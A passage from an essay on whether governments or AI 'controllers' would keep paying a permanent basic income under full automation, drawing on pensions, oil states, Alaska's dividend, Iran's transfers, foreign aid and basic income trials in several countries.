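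Even a popular pension can fall behind the economy. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) projects that the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 of working age will rise from 33 in 2025 to 52 in 2050. Yet the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* projects that spending will rise only from 8.8 to 10 percent of output. If both projections are right, pension spending per old person will fall by about 28 percent relative to output per person of working age.

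Most pensioners might not notice if their pensions fell behind economic growth. If output per person of working age grew by 1.5 percent a year, spending per old person would still be about 5 percent higher in 2050 than now, after inflation. Germany and Sweden have already let pensions fall behind in this way. A permanent payment could also fall behind without leaving anyone poor, as long as the economy kept growing and the payment kept up with prices.

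### Governments that live on oil

Pensioners in rich countries live among millions of taxpayers. A government that sells oil needs far fewer of them, because a small workforce, often foreign, can produce most of the national income. Oil states are therefore the nearest thing to a large-scale trial of what governments do when they can get rich without their people. Drago and Laine rely on this comparison, but oil states have treated their people in very different ways:

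| Country | Oil revenue per person per year | What people receive | Whether they can vote the government out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About $12,000 in 2024 | Public services, and a state fund worth about $350,000 per person | Yes |
| Kuwait | About $13,000 in 2024–25, or $40,000 per citizen | Citizens get state jobs, cheap energy, free health care and housing help | No |
| Equatorial Guinea | Very roughly $3,000, on average, from 2000 to 2013 | Roads and public buildings, but little health care or schooling | No |

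Norway was a democracy with a working tax system long before it found a large oil field in 1969. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, which covers roughly a quarter of the national budget. Norwegians don't receive a dividend, and most still work and pay high taxes, so Norway's experience is evidence that democratic institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they could survive the end of work.

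Kuwait comes closer to what full automation might look like. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies, as robots would, and have no claim on the oil money. Only about a third of residents are citizens, and around four in five employed citizens work for the state, often in jobs the country could manage without. In early 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and over a year of free food. The gifts officially marked two national anniversaries, but the uprisings must have influenced the decision.

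Kuwait's ruling family has been generous for decades to citizens whose work it hardly needs. But it does need the loyalty of these citizens, who number only about 1.5 million, share a long history with the family, and staff the army and police. The emir suspended parliament in 2024, and the payments and state jobs continued. This is a mildly encouraging sign that such support can last without an elected parliament, though two years is a short test.

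Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, is the strongest case against expecting governments to keep paying people whose work they do not need. President Teodoro Obiang seized power there in 1979, and oil companies made large discoveries in the 1990s. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, estimated that the government received about $45 billion from oil between 2000 and 2013. In the years for which it could find figures, health and education each got only 2 or 3 percent of the budget. A French court later convicted Obiang's son, the vice president, of embezzling public money to buy assets including a Paris mansion and a fleet of cars.

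It would have taken little generosity to vaccinate every child. If full vaccination cost $60 per child and there were about 38,000 births a year, the total would have been around $2.3 million a year, or 0.07 percent of average yearly oil revenue. Yet in the 2010s the country had one of the lowest childhood vaccination rates in the world. Incompetence was probably part of the reason, since clinics also need trained nurses and working fridges. A superintelligence could supply both. But the government built a luxury resort with money it could have used to hire people to solve these problems.

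One ruler's record can't settle how another would behave. Someone who takes power in a coup and keeps it by force for over 40 years is probably less kind than the average founder of an AI company. But the case does rule out the idea that everyone will help strangers once the cost is small enough.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil itself makes governments less accountable. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces. Citizens who pay little tax may be less inclined to ask how the government spends its money.

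Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy without elections before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. On the whole, they found no such effect.

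Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect appears only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so it did little for a country's rulers. Many governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. If this is right, the danger from full automation would be greatest where the people who command the police and army also receive the income from the machines. Haber and Menaldo's results suggest that existing democracies have less to fear, but even oil states usually need people to guard the wells, and a fully automated state might not.

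### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal but cannot spend it. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017), the amendment sent the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". It did not promise anyone a dividend. The legislature created the dividend in 1980 through an ordinary law that set the amount by formula.

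For more than three decades the state followed the formula. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the government could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83 percent said no. The dividend then looked about as secure as a government payment can be.

Then oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large deficit. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the money for that year's dividend from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million (Alaska Supreme Court, *Wielechowski v. State*, 2017). Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. Walker called the veto the hardest decision of his time as governor but said it was necessary to protect future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

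A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment, but they lost. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue in advance for a particular purpose, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made no exception for spending the fund's income. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. The formula is still in the statute, but the legislature and governor don't have to follow it.

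Since then the amount has depended on yearly budget bargaining. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900, and legislators settled on $1,000. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that this was the smallest ever, adjusted for inflation. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth more than $3,000 today. For 2026 the state is paying $1,200, including $200 for energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

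The fund has meanwhile done well, and was worth $86.3 billion in February, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The state draws about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. Five percent of the February value would be $4.3 billion, or about $7,200 for each of the nearly 600,000 people who receive the dividend. They get a sixth of that, and the rest mostly pays for public services. The draw now supplies more than 60 percent of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund's First 50 Years* (2026).

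Alaskans pay no state income tax or state sales tax, and a larger dividend would mean introducing one or spending less on things like schools, so many voters may prefer the smaller cheque. But Alaska's history shows that protecting a fund is not enough to protect the dividend. The constitution protected the principal, and the state kept it intact while redirecting most of the income.

Full automation would change the politics of such a dividend in two ways. After hundredfold growth, the same 5 percent draw would be about $720,000 per recipient, so a government could easily pay for both schools and a comfortable income. People would also depend on the dividend. Most Alaskans have wages or pensions, so they can treat a missing $1,000 as an annoyance. People with no other income would fight much harder to keep their payments, and would suffer far more if they lost them.

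### Iran's cash transfers

A government can also let a payment shrink without deciding anything. In December 2010 Iran sharply raised the prices of petrol, electricity and other subsidised goods, and began paying nearly every citizen 455,000 rials a month (about $45 at the time) in compensation. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income, making them one of the largest universal cash transfers any country has tried.

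The payment stayed at 455,000 rials for about the next 11 years while prices rose roughly tenfold, so by the end it bought about a tenth as much. Inflation averaged about 23 percent a year, which halves the value of a fixed sum every three years and four months. The government also stopped paying many better-off families, but inflation caused most of the program's decline.

The government's own income from higher fuel prices lost value too, because it didn't raise those prices in line with inflation either. Sanctions strained its finances further by cutting oil exports. A rich controller would be under much less pressure to save money by letting a payment erode. But inflation erodes any payment that isn't regularly raised, so this could happen even if nobody particularly wanted the payment to end.

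Gradual cuts are also harder to resist. When Iran raised petrol prices overnight in November 2019, protests broke out across the country, and security forces killed at least 300 people. By then, inflation had taken most of the value of the cash payment, but gradually rather than on a single day. In January 2026, with protests over the cost of living spreading again, the government announced a new monthly credit worth about $7 a person. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a selfish elite pays when it is afraid, but the government was also still prepared to shoot protesters.

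Tying a payment to prices would prevent this kind of erosion, and the United States has raised Social Security benefits automatically with prices since 1975. Alaska's experience suggests that this works only if politicians cannot set the rule aside in the yearly budget.

### People outside the country

Pensioners, Kuwaitis and Alaskans all belong to the country that pays them. Foreign aid shows what governments do for foreigners. Most recipients can't vote or strike in the donor country, and few of its voters are related to them or expect to be in their position.

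In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in foreign aid. The main donors that report to the OECD gave $212 billion in 2024, or 0.33 percent of their combined income, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target. The average was about half a percent in the early 1960s, when people in rich countries had less than a third of their present income. As donors have grown richer, they have given more money but a smaller share of their income.

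In early 2025 the United States cancelled most of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency, and closed the agency in July. Britain decided to cut aid from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent by 2027 and spend the money on defence. France and Germany also cut aid. In mid-2025 the OECD expected total aid to fall by 9 to 17 percent that year.

These cuts cost some of the world's poorest people their medicine and saved the average American or British taxpayer very little. American aid in 2024 was 0.22 percent of national income, while American governments redistribute about 25 percent at home. The cuts are strong evidence that a government may stop helping foreigners even when helping is cheap. Governments also use aid to win allies and discourage migration, and they count some of their spending on refugees at home as aid, so the figures probably overstate their generosity.

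If donor countries' economies grew a hundredfold, giving even 0.33 percent of their income could provide about $2,900 a year to everyone living outside them. That would end most extreme poverty. Paying each of those people $25,000 a year would take roughly 850-fold growth, or 1,700-fold if donors gave half as large a share. With enough growth, donations could eventually fund this income for people in countries that do not host the leading AI companies, but they would have to wait much longer than Americans.

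### Who counts as a member

Governments can also take away the citizenship that entitles people to benefits. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying citizens. Officials say they are correcting fraud and ending dual nationality, and have promised that many of the women will keep their benefits. But those benefits, which the women had considered a right, now depend on the government keeping its promise.

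Some Native American tribes have faced a similar problem with casino income. Since 1988 federal law has allowed tribes to share gambling profits among their members if the government approves the plan. Tribes also decide who their members are. Researchers have counted around 80 tribes, out of more than 570, that have removed members in recent decades. The Pechanga Band in southern California, which was paying each adult over $100,000 a year, removed more than 200 adults in 2004 and 2006 after disputes about their ancestry. Those people lost their payments, and federal courts generally refuse to hear such cases because tribes are self-governing.

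Tribal leaders usually say they are enforcing their membership rules, and money isn't always the motive. The Nooksack Tribe in Washington State removed about 300 members although it had no large casino payments to protect. Most tribes that share casino income have not removed members on this scale, and the Graton Rancheria in California, which has a large casino, bans removals in its constitution.

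The incentive to exclude people still exists, and growth does not weaken it. If a group divides a fixed pool of money equally and expels a quarter of its members, everyone who remains gets a third more, whether each share was $1,000 or $1 million. A payment fixed at 1 percent of output would give its recipients the same incentive, and the controllers could let them act on it without giving up anything.

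A fixed payment per person would remove recipients' incentive to expel one another, because a smaller group would not raise anyone's income. It would instead give the controllers a reason to remove people, since each removal would save them $25,000 a year. After millionfold growth that saving would be trivial to them, whereas recipients who divided a shared pool would still gain as much, proportionally, from a smaller group. The fixed payment is therefore safer if recipients are more likely to exclude people to increase their own income than the controllers are to do so for a trivial saving.

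## What basic income experiments show

If the controllers did agree to pay everyone, billions of people would have to build their lives around money they had not earned. Trials of basic income give some idea of how people do this. Americans have run more than 250 of them over the past decade, according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026), a report by a campaign group. Five of the most informative trials, in the United States and elsewhere, picked people or villages at random and followed a comparison group:

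| Trial | Who received the money | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 people who got $50 a month |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 with middling incomes | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 1,580 people |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | About 173,000 other unemployed people |
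| Baby's First Years (US), from 2018 | 400 low-income mothers of newborns | $333 a month | 6 years | 600 mothers who got $20 a month |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month, or about $500 at once | 12 years, 2 years or a lump sum | 100 villages that got nothing |

### Work and spare time

OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory that Altman backed, organised the American trial in Texas and Illinois. The payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income was about 29 cents lower than it would have been.

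Recipients mostly spent the extra time on leisure. They recorded their days on a phone app, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Answers to 35 questions about pay, hours and conditions showed no improvement in recipients' jobs, though supporters of basic income often hope that it will let people hold out for better ones. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not measurably more likely to start one. Those in their twenties may have studied slightly more, though this could be chance.

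The drop in work grew during the trial and then seemed to shrink near the end, when recipients started looking for jobs. They knew when the payments would end, and someone who leaves a career for three years has to explain the gap afterwards. People might therefore give up more work for a permanent payment. Lottery winners keep their money for good, but Vivalt and colleagues judge that their recipients cut back more than the winners in two earlier studies and less than those in a third, so a lasting windfall does not always have a larger effect.

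In Germany, *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no fall in employment, a small but statistically insignificant shift to part-time work, and slightly more people in training. But the trial was too small to rule out an effect like the American one. A fall of 3.9 percentage points in employment among 122 people would mean only about five fewer people with jobs.

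The Finnish trial tested a narrower question. Its €560 payment replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size, but recipients could keep the new payment if they found work. This made taking a job much more worthwhile, yet it had no significant effect on employment in the first year. In the second year of measurement, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. The government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people partway through, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the basic income.

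Alaska's dividend comes closer to a permanent payment because it has no end date, although the state has cut it. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Their explanation is that some people worked less, while Alaskans' spending in shops and restaurants created jobs for others. Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that larger dividends led people to work somewhat fewer hours. Neither result is much evidence of how people would respond to an income they could live on, because the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019.

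In poorer countries, cash often leads people to work more. A review of 115 studies, which Knight (2026) summarises in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*, found that transfers raised labour supply, income, school enrolment and psychological wellbeing. A farmer who uses the cash to buy a sewing machine has a new way to earn money, whereas most American recipients already had access to the tools their jobs required.

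### Health, wellbeing and children

In the first year, the American payments reduced recipients' stress, gave them more reliable access to food and made them more satisfied with their lives. Most of these gains had faded by the second year, and by the end recipients were no happier than the comparison group. *Does Income Affect Health?*, by Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), reports that recipients used hospitals and dentists more, but their physical health did not improve, either by their own account or in clinical tests.

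The money did not make recipients much more financially secure, either. They spent most of it, and although their credit scores rose, they were no less likely to fall behind on debts or go bankrupt, according to the summary of a companion paper by Miller, in *New Research*. The researchers' preferred estimate is that recipients ended the three years with about $1,000 less in net wealth than the comparison group, though the true effect could easily be a gain.

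The German results were much better. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), reports large improvements in mental health and wellbeing. Recipients also saved more and felt more in control of their lives. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, a separate German-language report by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), found that recipients gave nearly 8 percent of the money to charity, family or friends.

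One possible reason for the difference is that the German recipients lived alone and had earned €1,100 to €2,600 a month after tax, according to Frankfurt School, a business school that took part in the research. They could save the money or spend it on themselves. The average household in the American trial had three people and an income of about $29,900 a year, so a similar payment had to cover more needs. The American trial also began during the pandemic, when extra cash may have been unusually reassuring. With only 122 German recipients, some of the difference could be due to chance.

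The Finnish recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, and the comparison group rated theirs at 6.8. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey, and recipients who were pleased with the payment may have been more likely to reply.

Many researchers expected cash to help young children most. OpenResearch's *Key findings parenting and child outcomes* describes two ways this could happen. Parents could buy better food, housing and books, or become less stressed and more patient. Baby's First Years tested this from birth. In 2022, its researchers reported that one-year-olds in the group receiving larger payments showed more of a kind of brain activity associated with later learning.

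By age four, the promising sign had disappeared. The extra money had made no difference to seven measures of child development, according to Newser's *Giving Cash to Poor Families Might Not Help the Kids* (2025). The pandemic and the government relief that went to both groups may have hidden some benefit, and effects could also appear later. But four years of payments worth $4,000 a year is a serious test, and the result is evidence against expecting a modest income to transform childhood.

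In rural Kenya, by contrast, infant mortality fell by 48 percent in households that received cash from GiveDirectly, according to TIME (2026). The charity's chief executive points out that a good hospital is no use to a pregnant woman who cannot afford to travel there. Cash seems to do the most good where people lack something basic that they can buy, so the case for including poor countries in a permanent payment is stronger than the American trials alone would suggest.

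### The promise of twelve years in Kenya

GiveDirectly's largest basic income trial, which began in 2018, can separate the effect of money from the effect of expecting more of it. In 44 villages, the charity promised every adult about $22.50 a month for 12 years. In another 80 it promised the same monthly amount for two years, and in 71 it paid each adult about $500 up front. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the villages after nearly two years, when all three groups had received about the same amount. The first two groups differed mainly in how long they expected the payments to continue.

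Compared with villages that got nothing, the changes, including farms as well as other businesses, were:

| | Promised 12 years | Promised 2 years | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses | +14% | +5% | +20% |
| Revenue | +41% | +15% | +72% |
| Revenue minus costs | +52% | +27% | +65% |

To see why a promise could matter so much, suppose a couple receives $45 a month between them and wants to open a shop that needs $600 of stock. If they save half the money, they will need about 27 months. A two-year promise would end before they could open the shop, while a 12-year promise would let them open it and still rely on nearly ten years of payments to restock the shelves or get through a bad season. A couple with a lump sum could open the shop at once.

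The way people saved supports this explanation. Many Kenyans belong to savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. Families with the 12-year promise paid far more into these clubs than other families, and the difference equaled about a fifth of their transfers. They were apparently turning small payments into sums large enough to invest.

The comparison between the 12-year and two-year payments is less certain than the table suggests. If the length of the promise made no difference, gaps this large in revenue and in the number of businesses would still appear by chance about one time in eight. The evidence that a lump sum leads to more businesses than two years of small payments is much stronger. The lump sum also cost far less than the 12-year income, which will come to about $3,285 per adult. Andrew Zeitlin, an economist who was not involved in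 the study, told Michigan Public (2023) that this lower cost made the lump sum's success impressive.

People promised payments for 12 years had the largest fall in depression, about twice as large as in the lump-sum villages. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had already invested their lump sum worried about having nothing to fall back on. Yet the 12-year group felt less in control of their lives than people who got nothing, and this effect was weaker in the other two groups. The economists call this result puzzling. It may be a fluke, since they measured many things, but people might also feel less in control if their future depended on somebody else's decision.

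The villagers acted on the promise before they could know whether GiveDirectly would keep it. A false promise would have produced the same results for the first two years, as long as the villagers believed it. If controllers promised a permanent payment, people might likewise feel safer and take more risks long before anyone knew whether it was permanent. They would then have more to lose if the payments stopped. For example, a couple who borrowed to open a shop because they expected ten more years of income could end up worse off than if nobody had promised them anything.

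*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2020, villagers in the trial were less hungry and less depressed than people in the comparison villages, but had lost the extra income from their new businesses. The 12-year payments run until 2030, so their full effect is still unknown.

Evidence on one-off grants covers a longer period. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) gives early results from another of its programmes in Kenya, where recipients were still spending about 12 percent more than similar households up to seven years later. In Uganda, young people who received a grant earned more than others for four years, but the others had largely caught up by the ninth. Male recipients did better again during the pandemic, when the skills and tools they had acquired helped them keep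 their incomes.

### What would carry over to full automation

The most common objection to basic income, that it makes people lazy, would lose most of its economic importance if labour earned only a tiny share of all income. Today labour earns a little over half, so if everyone worked 5 percent less, output would fall by roughly 2.6 percent. If labour earned only half of 1 percent, the same drop in work would reduce output by about 0.025 percent. The government would also lose very little tax. In the German trial, the small shift to part-time work implied a revenue loss equal to about 7.5 percent of the payments, but this loss would nearly disappear if wages did.

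The business gains in Kenya might not occur under full automation either. A villager with savings can open a shop now because no machine does the job more cheaply. If machines did, the same villager might do better to buy shares. The lesson about planning would still apply, because someone promised 12 years of income could put part of it into investments that paid out afterwards.

Effects on health and purpose would matter far more, because people would have no jobs to occupy them. The trials are least informative about these effects, because nobody has yet paid a whole society to live without work. Most recipients kept whatever jobs they had, and their friends and neighbours went on working.

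Evidence from the Austrian village of Marienthal hints that people may fare badly without work. After the village's textile factory closed around 1930, sociologists found that residents' days became less structured and that they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, although they had more time to read and the library had stopped charging fees. Since 2020, a programme in the same village has guaranteed jobs to the long-term unemployed, and participants have gained a clearer daily routine and more social contact. EconfIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reviews this programme and the German basic income pilot, and was written by economists who helped to evaluate both.

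The villagers of the 1930s were also desperately poor, and they lived in a society that expected adults to work. Many retired people live happily without jobs because nobody thinks less of them for it. If nobody had to work, the shame of unemployment might disappear. How people would feel after 20 years is therefore very uncertain. Early results can mislead, as in the American trial, where the wellbeing results looked much better after one year than after three.

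Whether the payments would raise prices depends on whether sellers can supply more. In the Kenyan trial, Banerjee and colleagues detected no change in the price of consumer goods, and an earlier study nearby measured a rise of only 0.1 percent after transfers worth 15 percent of local output. Traders brought in more stock. But the value people put on their land rose by 15 to 20 percent. A programme in Malawi is now paying about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults (Knight 2026, *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy in Rural*). It should give a better test of what happens when money reaches nearly everyone.

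Supply does not always keep up with the extra demand that cash transfers create. In remote villages in the Philippines, where a large share of families received government transfers, the price of eggs and other fresh foods rose by around 6 to 8 percent. Families who did not qualify also paid these prices, and more of their young children were stunted. Robots and cheap transport would make such food shortages less likely, but they would not create more land where people want to live.

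### Trials test recipients and not payers

In a basic income trial, the funder agrees to pay before anyone signs up. Researchers then vary who gets the money and observe what those people do. They do not vary how powerful the funder is, or watch for decades to see whether the funder loses interest. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political attitudes explains that the researchers could study the effect of the cash itself because the money came from non-profits, not the government. This suited their purpose, but it meant deliberately separating the payment from politics.

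The sums are also tiny compared with the funders' resources. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million that the American trial paid out, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. That shows some willingness to spend money on studying basic income, but the amount was fixed and the spending had an end date.

The German pilot had even less realistic funders. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, around 140,000 private donors paid for it, more than 1,100 for each recipient, so an average gift of under €40 would have covered the payments. Under full automation, by contrast, a few controllers might have to support billions of people.

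Good results could still make people more willing to fund a basic income. If voters or those who control superintelligence worry that recipients will spend the money on alcohol, the Kenyan trial should reassure them, because recipients there reported less drinking among their neighbours. But such evidence can persuade only people who care what happens to the recipients, and some politicians object to basic income whatever the trials show. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have banned their local governments from running guaranteed income programmes. In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court blocked Harris County's programme before it had made any payments.

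Programmes that do run usually end when their money runs out. St. Paul, Minnesota, made its last $500 monthly payments in August 2025 and was still working out how much they had helped, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Does extra pay help poor families?* (2025).

### Ontario stopped and Ireland continued

In 2017 the Canadian province of Ontario promised about 4,000 people on low incomes a basic income for three years. A single person could receive up to C$16,989 a year, less half of anything they earned. During the 2018 election campaign, the opposition Progressive Conservatives indicated they would let the trial finish. They won in June, announced its cancellation at the end of July, and made the last payments in March 2019.

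The new government argued that the trial was expensive and was not helping people become independent. It also ended the evaluation that could have tested whether the trial was helping. Some recipients had enrolled in college or signed leases because they expected three years of income. They sued for breach of contract, and in 2024 a judge allowed them to proceed as a class action, though any money they win will arrive years after they needed it.

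Ireland, by contrast, extended its trial and then committed itself to a permanent successor. The trial began in 2022 and paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, picked at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. It was due to last three years, but the government extended it into early 2026. Before the government committed to the successor, an evaluation prepared for it had estimated that each euro of public money produced €1.39 in benefits, mostly from the artists' greater wellbeing.

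Ontario's trial cost about C$50 million a year and Ireland's about €34 million, roughly 0.03 percent of government spending in each case, so cost does not explain why Ontario stopped and Ireland continued. Ontario's trial came under a new government that had never wanted it. In Ireland, the same parties were in power for most of the trial, the recipients were popular and produced something the public valued, and the government had large tax receipts from American technology and drug companies.

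Ireland's decision also doesn't give any particular person a permanent income, even if the government keeps the new scheme going forever. It again has 2,000 places and pays each artist for three years, after which they have to sit out the next round.
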